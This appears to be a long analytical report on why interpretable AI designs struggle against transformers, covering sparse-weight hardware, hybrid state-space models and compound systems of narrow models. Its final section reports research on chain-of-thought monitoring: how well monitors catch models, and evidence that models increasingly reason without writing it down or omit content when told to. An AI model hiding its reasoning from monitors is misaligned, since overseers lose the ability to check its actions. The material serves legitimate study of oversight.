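
Suppose a dense model takes 1,000 milliseconds to process a batch of text. It spends 900 milliseconds multiplying by weights and 100 on other steps, such as comparing tokens in attention. If 99.9% of the weights are set to zero, the remaining multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds at tensor-core speed. On the other circuits they take 16.5 times as long, or about 15 milliseconds. The other steps still take 100 milliseconds, so the total is about 115 milliseconds and the model runs only 8.7 times as fast as the dense one.

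Even that is optimistic, because it ignores the time spent fetching scattered weights. On these figures, the slower circuits should beat the tensor cores once fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero, but the OpenAI team found that they did so only below about 1%. If sparse code breaks even at 1%, then when 0.1% of the weights are nonzero it should do the multiplications about 10 times as fast as dense code, rather than the 61 times that the chip's peak speeds imply.

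### What better kernels could fix

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Better kernels would help much more with running OpenAI's sparse models than with training them, because much of the computation in training is still dense.

Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications of about equal size. The first computes the layer's output, the second computes how the layer's inputs affected the loss, and the third computes how each weight should change. The first two use the sparse weights. The third multiplies two dense matrices, because the training method checks every possible connection, including those currently at zero, to see whether one should replace an existing connection. Even if the first two multiplications took no time, training would be only three times as fast.

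Removing weights gradually over the first half of training also limits the gain, because sparse kernels save nothing until nearly all the weights are gone. (For the largest, sparsest models, the removal takes up the first 80%.) The following estimates cover only the multiplications by weights, in a model that ends up with one nonzero weight in 1,000:

| Situation | Speedup if sparse code is 10 times as fast | Speedup at the chip's peak speeds |
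|---|---|---|
| Using the finished model | 10 | 61 |
| Training, with the third multiplication still dense | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Training, also with gradual removal of weights | 1.4 | 1.5 |

For training, then, changing the method matters more than writing faster kernels. Neither obstacle looks permanent. The team has tried removing most of the weights within the first few steps and reached a similar final loss. They also think they could approximate the third multiplication or spread its computation over many steps.

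The optimizer is harder to adapt. Adam, the standard method of adjusting weights, keeps two running averages for every possible connection. When the team kept these only for the most important connections, the model trained noticeably worse.

Gao and colleagues believe these problems are tractable, but they argue that no chip can make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. A chip that can send any weight to any arithmetic circuit needs extra wiring, which takes up space that a dense chip can fill with more arithmetic circuits.

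### Sparsity in regular patterns

One compromise is structured sparsity, which puts the zeros where the hardware can use them. Recent Nvidia chips can skip half of the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which can at most double the speed. *SlideSparse* (2026) measured the gain on an Nvidia A100, using the layer sizes of a language model with a billion parameters. The sparse layers ran 1.16 times as fast as dense ones when the chip processed 64 tokens at a time, and twice as fast at 8,192 tokens. The OpenAI team also tried this pattern and generally gained less than a factor of two.

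In 2020, Hooker thought it reasonable to predict that the next few generations of chips or kernels would overcome the bias against scattered zeros. But in *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026), Xia, Lion and colleagues found that a layer with only 5% of its weights left, in scattered positions, still ran slower than a dense one. Another pattern keeps or deletes whole blocks of weights. PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, also ran this pattern slower than dense code, but the team's own block kernels were 1.49 to 2.33 times as fast as dense code.

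These patterns give up much of what makes weight sparsity useful for interpretability. Most of OpenAI's models have 2,048 channels that a neuron can read from. Under the two-in-four rule, a neuron would keep 1,024 of those connections, too many to follow by hand. Blocks allow far fewer connections, but if the blocks are 32 by 32, a neuron that needs one input gets 32, and so do the 31 other neurons in its block. It would be worth testing whether such a network still has small circuits.

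Activation sparsity suits GPUs somewhat better. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models in which more than 99% of the neurons were inactive on a typical token. With custom kernels, their 2-billion-parameter model ran 20.5% faster and trained 21.9% faster than a dense one. It averaged 48.8% on seven benchmarks, against 49.1% for the dense model.

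Switching off 99% of the neurons gains only 20% partly because the first of the three weight matrices in each neuron layer has to run in full, since its output determines which neurons are active. If the neuron layers do 80% of a model's arithmetic, skipping all the avoidable work in the other two matrices would make the model at most 2.1 times as fast. The sparse models also had a higher loss, by less than 2%. By the simple formula for converting loss into compute, making up a full 2% would take about 1.4 times the compute, which is more than the kernels save. The result is still encouraging, because most interpretable designs make a model slower.

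### Chips that can skip zeros

Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 900,000 cores that each have their own memory. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the cores compute only on nonzero data, wherever the zeros are. *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024) found that, in a test on one large matrix, the speedup from skipping zeros closely followed the theoretical gain.

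The Cerebras chip does much worse at extreme sparsity. *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (Shah, Di and Becchi, 2026) reports that it multiplied matrices with 90% zeros up to 100 times as fast as an ordinary server CPU. Beyond 99% zeros, its advantage shrank, and in some cases it was slower than the CPU, because its cores had too little work and moving data on and off the chip took up a larger share of the time. In OpenAI's sparsest models, 99.9% of the weights are zero. These models might do better than the test matrices, which were streamed in from outside, because a small model's weights could stay on the chip. The comparison was with a CPU, so it doesn't show whether the chip would beat a GPU.

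At least one leading developer will soon have many of these chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy over $10 billion of Cerebras computing capacity through 2028. OpenAI wants it mainly for fast responses from models that write long outputs. But researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks when companies were building them for games, and sparse models could similarly end up using hardware acquired for another purpose.

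### Software, training recipes and people

Software can be an obstacle even when a suitable chip exists. Cerebras's PyTorch interface stores a sparse model as a full dense matrix plus a map of the zeros, so sparsity saves no memory. Shah and colleagues had to write their programs in the company's low-level language instead. Cetin and colleagues needed new GPU kernels. Three of the six authors work at Nvidia, and few interpretability teams have that kind of help.

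The OpenAI team had the expertise to use sparse kernels throughout but chose not to, because many of the changes would have meant restructuring their code in ways that made it harder to try new ideas quickly. This was sensible for a research project, but it means nobody found out how efficient their design could be.

People who train dense transformers can also start from training settings that others have already tested, whereas Gao and colleagues had to search for a new learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in every experiment. They also needed an unusual schedule for changing that rate as they removed weights.

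AI researchers develop skills that fit the tools of their time. Hooker writes that until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to master LISP or Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to program. Today's students learn PyTorch and transformers.

New hardware would be a slow way to close the gap. According to Hooker, a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. A chip built for an interpretable design is therefore a poor investment if the design's inventors may replace it next year.

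### Has AI research narrowed?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) searched AI papers posted to a large online archive by August 2020 for signs of lock-in. They used an algorithm to sort the abstracts into topics, then measured how evenly research was spread across the topics and how different the topics were. Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and, on most of their measures, stopped rising around 2017. Research involving companies was less diverse than the rest. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, were also among the institutions with the narrowest research.

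This is only modest evidence of lock-in. The topics included applications such as medical scans and advertising as well as methods, so a field could cover many of them with a single architecture. Researchers may also have crowded into deep learning simply because it worked. The data end before chatbots became popular, and more recent evidence is thinner. Mixtures of experts dominate among leading models, but that doesn't show which designs researchers were trying. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion models, which include Guide Labs' Steerling-8B.

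### Would AI-written kernels help the outsider?

If AI systems can write and tune GPU kernels cheaply, a small team with an unusual architecture will no longer need a group of Nvidia engineers. But developers of dense networks can use the same systems, and because the compute penalty is a ratio, it stays the same if both designs become 30% faster.

Sparse models probably have more to gain from AI-written code at first. Engineers have spent many years tuning dense multiplication, while Cetin and colleagues' kernels are still well short of the 2.1-fold limit above. If AI-written code made sparse models three times as fast and dense ones 10% faster, a penalty of 100 would fall to about 37. But a gain like that could happen only once, because sparse code would eventually approach its own limits. Developers of dense models also have far more money to spend on AI labour, which they can use to improve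 data and training methods as well as kernels. A fair test would give AI systems the same budget to speed up a sparse model and a dense one, and measure the penalty before and after.

### A proposal to change the hardware itself

*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) suggests that GPUs encourage developers to build opaque models. Decision trees and additive models are readable because they mostly keep features apart. GPU clusters move so much data so quickly that developers can connect every part of a model to every other part. On hardware with slow, narrow connections, developers would have to build models from more separate parts, and each part would need to be more capable to make up for the limited communication between them.

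Seet and colleagues don't expect companies to switch for interpretability alone. They hope that such hardware would also save energy, and that taxes on data centres that use a lot of power would make the saving attractive.

The proposal is speculative and has not been tested experimentally. Mechanical computing is the only existing option that Seet and colleagues rate as capable enough for a given amount of communication, and it is far too slow. Computers made of moving molecules look best in theory, but nobody can manufacture them yet.

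The brain is Seet and colleagues' main evidence that slow, local hardware can support intelligence. It is also the best objection to their plan, because nobody can interpret a brain. They reply that neurons compute functions unlike those people use in mathematics, and that engineers could choose functions that are easier to interpret. But then much of the interpretability would come from the choice of functions rather than from the hardware. Developers can also encourage local connections on ordinary chips. Seet and colleagues cite a training method that penalizes long connections, which made small networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance.

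### How much of the penalty can hardware explain?

Hardware matters most for OpenAI's weight-sparse models. The team ran them largely with dense code, so their 100- to 1,000-fold penalty probably includes all the multiplications by zero. If so, sparse kernels that were 10 times as fast would cut the penalty for using the sparsest models to 10- to 100-fold. The training penalty would fall only to 40- to 400-fold as long as one of the three multiplications in training stayed dense, even if the team removed the weights early. At the chip's peak speeds, and with every training problem solved, both penalties could fall to 1.6- to 16-fold, but nobody has come close to that.

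Hardware explains much less of the gap for the other designs. Perfect kernels could remove the larger ParityTransformer's extra time per token, but it would still need more text, so its penalty would fall only from 8 to 6.7. Guide Labs' concept module adds little arithmetic to a large model, and the transformer underneath already suits GPUs. Funding sparse chips and kernels would therefore most help the design that is furthest behind, and would probably still leave it at least 10 times as expensive as a dense model.

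## Why have rival architectures near parity not displaced the transformer?

Even if an interpretable design ran well on ordinary chips, developers would still need a reason to change an architecture they know. State-space models, for example, have not displaced the transformer, even though they suit GPUs, have been close to it in quality since 2023, and need much less compute on long texts. Many developers now build them into transformers, but leading models with published designs keep some attention layers.

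### A memory that doesn't grow

When a transformer's attention step reaches a new token, it compares that token with every earlier one. To do this, it keeps a cache of two lists of numbers (a key and a value) for each token so far. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and one of a million tokens takes about 500 billion.

A state-space model replaces the cache with a state, a summary of fixed size that it updates at each token. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the update in Mamba-2, a widely used version, which is roughly

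new state = a × old state + information from the current token

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token, so the model can learn when to forget. If a averages 0.99, information stored 500 tokens ago has faded to 0.7% of its original strength; if a averages 0.999, 61% remains.

Linear attention gets a similar update by simplifying attention so that the model can add up keys and values as it reads. In Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, each linear-attention head has a state of 128 × 128, or 16,384, numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary attention head of the same width would store 256 numbers per token, so its cache would outgrow that state after 64 tokens and be about 15,600 times as large after a million.

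A small state can't hold everything exactly. Suppose a state of two numbers has to store three people's house numbers. The model stores Ann's 5 along the direction (1, 0) and Bob's 3 along (0, 1), so the state is (5, 3), and reading along Ann's direction gives 5. Cy's 10 has to go in a direction that overlaps both, say (0.6, 0.8). This adds (6, 8), making the state (11, 11), so reading Ann's number now gives 11. Some newer designs, such as DeltaNet, first read what is already stored along a direction and write only the difference. That would give 7.76 for Ann, which is closer but still wrong.

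In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove that every model with a fixed-size state is limited in how much text it can copy. A state of b bits has 2^b possible settings. Once there are more possible texts than settings, two different texts must leave the model in the same state, and it can't copy both correctly. A two-layer transformer can copy far longer texts because it can look back at them.

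### From Mamba to hybrids

*Mamba* (2023) introduced state-space models that selectively retain information, aiming to match transformers with compute that grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Researchers had already tried many ways to reduce the compute that attention needs. Gwern, who keeps a long list of these attempts, concluded in mid-2023 that none had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches.

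Early comparisons with equivalent transformers used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, ran a much larger one at Nvidia. They trained models with about 8 billion parameters on the same 3.5 trillion tokens:

| Test (scores in %) | Transformer | Pure Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tasks | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
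| MMLU, with five worked examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 53.4 | 51.9 | 58.7 |

Mamba-2, a pure state-space model, had a higher average score than the transformer, but it couldn't reliably look up information in its prompt. The transformer could find a person's phone number in lists of up to about 4,000 tokens, the longest text it had trained on. Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, usually giving a number that shared several digits with the right one. More training didn't fix this, and telling the model beforehand whose number it would need helped only partly.

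Mamba-2 also had trouble with the multiple-choice format. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, it scored 29% on MMLU when it had to answer with a letter, compared with 46% for the transformer and 25% for guessing. When the test instead measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer, Mamba-2 scored 38% and the transformer 39%. Mamba-2 seemed to have learned about as much as the transformer but struggled to connect an answer to its letter.

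The hybrid solved most of these problems with only 4 attention layers among its 56. Another 24 were Mamba-2 layers, and the rest were ordinary layers of neurons. It beat the transformer on all 12 tasks, and Waleffe and colleagues predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast after a long input. A version trained on longer texts looked up phone numbers perfectly in lists of more than 150,000 tokens. (A few tasks that required combining several documents still gave the hybrids trouble.)

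More than a year later, in *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) described a Moonshot model that they say is the first of its kind to outperform full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. The model has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. *Kimi Linear* reports a cache 75% smaller than with full attention, and generation up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

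Moonshot then scaled the design up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, released in July 2026. This hybrid came close to the frontier, finishing just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

### What leading models use now

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of published model designs, shows how developers mix the two kinds of layer. "Recurrent" here covers both state-space and linear-attention layers:

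| Model | Released | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Recurrent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Ling 2.5 (Ant Group) | February 2026 | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | August 2026 | 34 | 11 | 76% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 69 | 24 | 74% |

As of late November, 24 of the 93 entries dated 2026 have recurrent layers, and all 24 also have attention. Several of these are modified copies of others. hfviewer, a site that tracks a larger set of models, found linear attention in 29% of new models in the quarter when K3 appeared, up from almost none a year earlier.

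The trend is mixed. Lynskey notes in the companion to *Beyond Standard LLMs* that the Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in its M1 model and went back to ordinary attention in M2. IBM's Granite 4 family included Mamba hybrids, but the 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 has 64 attention layers and no recurrent ones. DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.4 and Meta's largest open model don't use recurrent layers either.

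OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models. In early 2026, Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* gave a roughly 50% chance that one of the three leading closed models was a hybrid, but called this "a total guess".

### Why attention survived

The gap in recall is the best explanation for the failure of pure state-space models. It was easy to miss because average scores hid it, and the same thing happens when developers convert finished transformers. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, compared several conversions with a much simpler change, which lets the model see only the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta:

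| Version | Average of six multiple-choice tests | School mathematics (written answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.5% | 50.8% |
| Converted to linear attention (LoLCATs) | 70.3% | 0.6% |
| Short window, no extra training | 71.8% | 49.2% |

The converted model lost about two points on multiple choice (tested with a 64-token window) and nearly all of its ability to work through a mathematics problem (tested with a 512-token window). These conversions used little compute, so the result is weak evidence about models that use linear attention from the start of training. But anyone who converts a dense model into an interpretable one should test it on long written answers as well as on loss.

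Hybrids took so long to spread partly because switching is difficult, and not because of weak recall, which Nvidia had shown in 2024 could be mostly fixed with a few attention layers. The Allen Institute for AI built Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model almost identical to its earlier Olmo 3 except for the new layers. The hybrid was about twice as efficient to train. But Interconnects reports that the software for running it was so immature that reinforcement learning took more compute than with Olmo 3. Olmo 3's recipe for later training also gave mixed results on the hybrid, improving knowledge but worsening long reasoning.

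These costs seem temporary. Interconnects estimated that the software problems would take another three to six months to fix, and by the summer SGLang, a popular program for running models, had a memory system that could handle K3's two kinds of layer. Someone has to pay for the work in the meantime, which is easier to justify when the new layers are expected to lower bills.

Few organizations can afford to test a rival architecture at a convincing size. Each of Nvidia's longer training runs took about 1.8 × 10^23 operations by the usual estimate, roughly 1,100 times as many as the largest ParityTransformer. No interpretable design has had a comparable test against a well-trained transformer. Nvidia's result gave developers a specific design to try, but it didn't lead them to abandon attention.

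Meanwhile, attention has become more efficient. Many developers now restrict most attention layers to nearby tokens, or use a small selector to pick which earlier tokens to read. DeepSeek V4 heavily compresses its cache, so the part that grows with context length takes 9.6 KiB per token, against 27 KiB for the hybrid Kimi K3. At a million tokens, that is about 10 GiB against 27 GiB. A rival architecture whose main advantage is using less memory can therefore lose that advantage even if transformers adopt none of its layers.

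Moonshot has combined the two approaches. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro keeps K3's 69 linear-attention layers, while each of the other 24 now reads at most 2,048 selected tokens at a time.

Together, these developments seem to show developers adding useful parts of rival architectures to the transformer, and keeping its name, more than replacing it. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* still calls K3 a transformer, although about three quarters of its attention layers are the new kind. On Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), 19 forecasters put the chance that they will be on 1 January 2027 at 98%. That confidence may partly reflect how much a design can change and still count as a transformer.

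Absorbing a rival's layers into the transformer also avoids the lock-in in Arthur's model, where each buyer must choose technology A or B outright. A developer can replace three quarters of the attention layers and keep the training text, the chips and most of the code.

### DeepMind's case for the incumbent

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, argue that the current way of developing AI will probably remain dominant for the foreseeable future. They wanted to know which kind of AI Google DeepMind's safety research should prepare for. Three of their claims concern rivals:

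- The current paradigm has a first-mover advantage. Companies have bought chips and planned data centres around it, and universities and employers have trained people to work on it.
- As long as it keeps delivering progress, investors have less reason to fund alternatives, which are riskier and take longer to pay off. Switching could also leave them with expensive equipment they can't fully use.
- No mature alternative shows anything close to the same promise.

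Shah and colleagues note, against their own argument, that investors have more reason to back a cheaper alternative if frontier models keep getting more expensive. The spread of hybrids partly supports this, because attention takes a lot of compute on long inputs and companies funded research on layers that need less. But that funding improved the transformer instead of creating a competitor to it.

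A second difficulty is that they define the paradigm broadly. They include systems that use large amounts of computation and data for learning and search, along with new algorithms that make this more efficient. Their examples of a real alternative are systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human brains. The definition includes hybrids, sparse transformers and Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, so the argument doesn't show that interpretable language models will fail. Such models can even share some of the incumbent's advantages, such as its training text and engineers, though scattered sparse weights run inefficiently on its chips.

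The transformer itself replaced an earlier architecture, the LSTM, so displacement is possible. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, betting that another architecture will bring as big a gain as transformers did over LSTMs, though his bet isn't evidence that one will. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute, whereas in Olmo's experiments the best hybrid's lead over the transformer held steady as the models grew. A lead that keeps growing will eventually justify almost any effort to switch. When the gain stays at twofold, developers can weigh it against the trouble of rebuilding their software.

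### Components and replacements

Hybrids cost developers less, yet it took over two years from *Mamba* for one to become the main design of a flagship series such as Qwen. The interpretable designs measured so far cost developers more, and many of their customers may not want to pay for interpretability. An interpretable design near parity is therefore unlikely to displace the transformer on its own, since hybrids near parity didn't do so even with a direct saving.

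Getting a component adopted looks easier than replacing the whole transformer. Guide Labs' concept module and the ParityTransformer's bottleneck leave most of the transformer unchanged, while OpenAI's weight-sparse training changes every matrix in the network and is closer to a full replacement.

Developers may not have to train a new model from scratch to change architecture. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes turning trained transformers into hybrids by choosing which layers keep full attention. Moonshot similarly made K3.1 Pro from K3 by converting 24 layers during later training. An interpretable component that developers could add to a trained model would avoid much of the cost of switching, though it would still have to preserve the model's abilities.

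Partial adoption, however, helps interpretability less than it helps memory. Replacing three quarters of the attention layers with linear ones shrinks the cache by about three quarters, but making three quarters of the layers readable doesn't explain three quarters of an answer, because every answer also passes through the opaque layers, where the crucial step could happen. A readable component is most useful where it covers a complete step that somebody needs to check, such as choosing which documents to use.

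Developers also choose the mix of layers by performance. Waleffe and colleagues varied the share of attention layers in small models and found the lowest loss at about 8%. If a developer tuned the share of readable layers the same way, and each one raised the loss, the best share would be zero. The developer would keep some only if a customer or regulator cared about something other than loss.

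## Can systems composed of narrow models and tools compete with one general model?

A developer can build a system that people can partly follow, even if every network in it is opaque, by splitting the work among narrow programs that exchange readable messages. These messages are text, forms and figures that a person could have written, so people can inspect them, unlike the lists of numbers that experts inside a single network pass to each other.

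### An insurance claim in three steps

Suppose a customer writes to an insurer: "The pipe under the sink had been dripping for weeks. On 3 March it burst. Repairs came to $6,200." The policy covers sudden bursts but not gradual leaks, pays for repairs up to $10,000, and leaves the customer to bear the first $500. Three programs handle the letter:

| Part | Message it passes on | What an auditor can check |
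|---|---|---|
| Extractor (a language model) | Cause: burst pipe. Date: 3 March. Cost: $6,200 | Whether each entry matches the letter |
| Rule engine (ordinary software) | Covered, under the rule on sudden bursts | Whether the rule is right and the engine followed it |
| Calculator | $6,200 − $500 = $5,700 | Everything |

The auditor can't see why the extractor wrote "burst pipe" instead of "gradual leak". The record also leaves out the dripping, so anyone who reads only the messages will see nothing wrong with the decision. Making the extractor quote the sentence behind each entry wouldn't help here, because "On 3 March it burst" supports the entry. Someone has to read the original letter to find out about the dripping.

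The form works like a concept bottleneck between two programs, so it loses any information that has no box. A free-text box would keep the detail about the dripping, but the rule engine can't process free text, so the insurer would need a second language model. The form does prevent concept leakage, because the rule engine responds only to the words "burst pipe". The extractor can't pass it extra information, as one half of a jointly trained network can with the other.

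Small errors also add up. If each form has ten entries and the extractor gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, only 82% of its forms will be entirely correct.

### From AI services to small models in agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, as an alternative to picturing very advanced AI as one mind pursuing its goals. One of those tasks is developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), thought the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. One objection is that a single system trained on everything might work better, because what it learns from one task helps with others. OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's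 report, and much of the field then moved toward such systems.

Five years later, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) observed in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that the best results increasingly came from systems with several components. They define a compound AI system as one that uses multiple interacting parts, such as repeated model calls, programs that look up documents, or external tools. *Compound AI Systems Beat Monolithic Models* recounts one of their examples, in which Microsoft chained several calls to GPT-4 and beat the model's ordinary accuracy on medical exams by 9%.

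This is good evidence that systems beat single model calls, but weaker evidence that their parts can be narrow or that people can read what they do. Microsoft's system was the same large model used more cleverly. ToolPilot's *An in-depth look at the evolution from models to compound AI systems* describes another example, Google's AlphaCode 2, which generated up to a million candidate programs for a problem and then filtered them. Each program was readable, but a million are too many for people to read.

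Researchers at the chip company Nvidia argued for building agents from narrow models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). An agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, usually with tools. The paper argues that most of those steps are repetitive and simple enough for a small model, meaning one that runs on a consumer device (in 2025, usually under 10 billion parameters). A model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. As evidence of quality, the researchers cited Microsoft's Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that matched 30-billion-parameter models on common sense and coding, and Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, which beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools.

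"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates what share of the calls to a large model in three open-source agents a specialized small model could handle reliably. The estimates are 60% for an agent that imitates a software company, 40% for one that automates office workflows and 70% for one that operates programs through the screen. These are judgements, since the researchers didn't swap the models and measure the results.

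Even if the judgements are right, the large model still accounts for most of the bill. If all calls initially cost the same, and small models take over 60% of them at a twentieth of the price, the total falls to 43% of the original. It would fall only to 40% if the small models were free.

Small models aren't interpretable either, since nobody can follow 7 billion weights. But they are so much cheaper to run than large models that an interpretable model could cost more than an ordinary small one and still save money. If it cost eight times as much to run as an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, it would still cost only 27% to 80% as much as the large model it replaced. It might not do the job well enough, though, given how far Steerling-8B fell behind its competitors after instruction tuning.

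The division of labour is also awkward for anyone who wants explanations, because it leaves the cases people most want to audit to the large models. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgement.

### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives a clear record of how specialized systems have fared against general ones. Contestants must write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each.

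In 2024, systems that combined narrow models with tools were ahead of general models at olympiad mathematics. AlphaGeometry paired a language model with a symbolic solver. The model suggested extra points or lines to draw, and the solver used fixed rules to work out everything that followed, so a person could check each deduction. That July, Google DeepMind tested its successor on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems alongside AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. However, people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while human contestants get nine hours in total.

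| Year | System | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (specialized) | 28 |
| 2025 | Language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 35 |
| 2026 | RedNote's language model dots-note-3.0 | 42 |

The later scores come from Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The 2025 models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, though Google gave its model a collection of good solutions and some tips on olympiad problems. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reports that a second Chinese company also achieved full marks in 2026, alongside RedNote, a Chinese social media company. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), an investor then tried the problems on four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the mathematics start-up Axiom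 Math. All four got the full 42, as did seven of the 666 human contestants.

So the specialists have lost their lead but may not have fallen behind, and the contest can no longer show whether they or the general models are better. But a general model can do much more than mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, for a model that also leads at software engineering and at operating a computer. To compete, a specialist that only matches it at mathematics has to be cheaper or easier to check.

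Proofs became harder to check along the way, since a computer could verify AlphaProof's answers but the prose proofs of 2025 needed expert graders. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, suggests treating innovations in compound systems as early signs of what frontier models will be able to do. If that pattern holds, the divisions between the parts may be temporary, because the next model learns to do internally what the last system did in separate steps.

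### Why the general model kept the planning

Tools spread quickly because developers give up almost no ability by using them. A calculator multiplies exactly, a database holds today's prices, and a model only has to write a line of text to use either.

A fixed pipeline requires someone to foresee the cases it will handle. The insurer's three programs have no step for a letter that also cancels the policy, or an invoice made out to the customer's brother. Engineers can keep adding branches, but a general model can often handle cases that nobody listed. In its own case studies, the Nvidia team leaves adaptive planning and unexpected errors to large models.

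Economics also favors general models. Companies have invested heavily in central services that host one general model. The Nvidia team concede that such a service is easier to keep in use than one that hosts a specialist, and that agents built on large models have a considerable head start. When a developer upgrades the general model, every step that uses it may improve at once. In one test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks at about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes each. A model like that can operate ordinary software through the screen, so developers don't have to build a special interface for it.

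An auditor of such an agent can see every tool call and its result, but not why the planner made the call. Suppose an agent handling the burst pipe looks up the customer's payment history before refusing the claim. The auditor can see the lookup in the log but can't tell from it whether the history affected the refusal.

### Can people rely on what a model writes down?

Besides tool calls, the log may contain the planner's chain of thought, the reasoning that most planners write out before they act. If this text accurately reflected the reasons for the planner's actions, the opacity of the underlying network would matter much less.

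In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, reports that longer reasoning generally makes a model easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) had not materially reduced monitorability at the largest scale tested. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but takes more compute to run.

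In other tests, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. That is reassuring, because a model that can't control what it writes there would struggle to hide a plan from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more training after the main run reduced it.

Few people expected models' chains of thought to stay monitorable without effort. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions might damage monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end it.

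On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, while the models the institute had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

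Going from 6 minutes to 40 is a large jump. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the length of task models can do without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. At that rate, the jump would take about 2.7 years, though the comparison is loose because the two studies measure difficulty differently. A model that can do 40-minute tasks without written reasoning can leave much of its reasoning out of the text.

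AISI also told models to omit particular content from their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test didn't measure how often models omit content without being told to.

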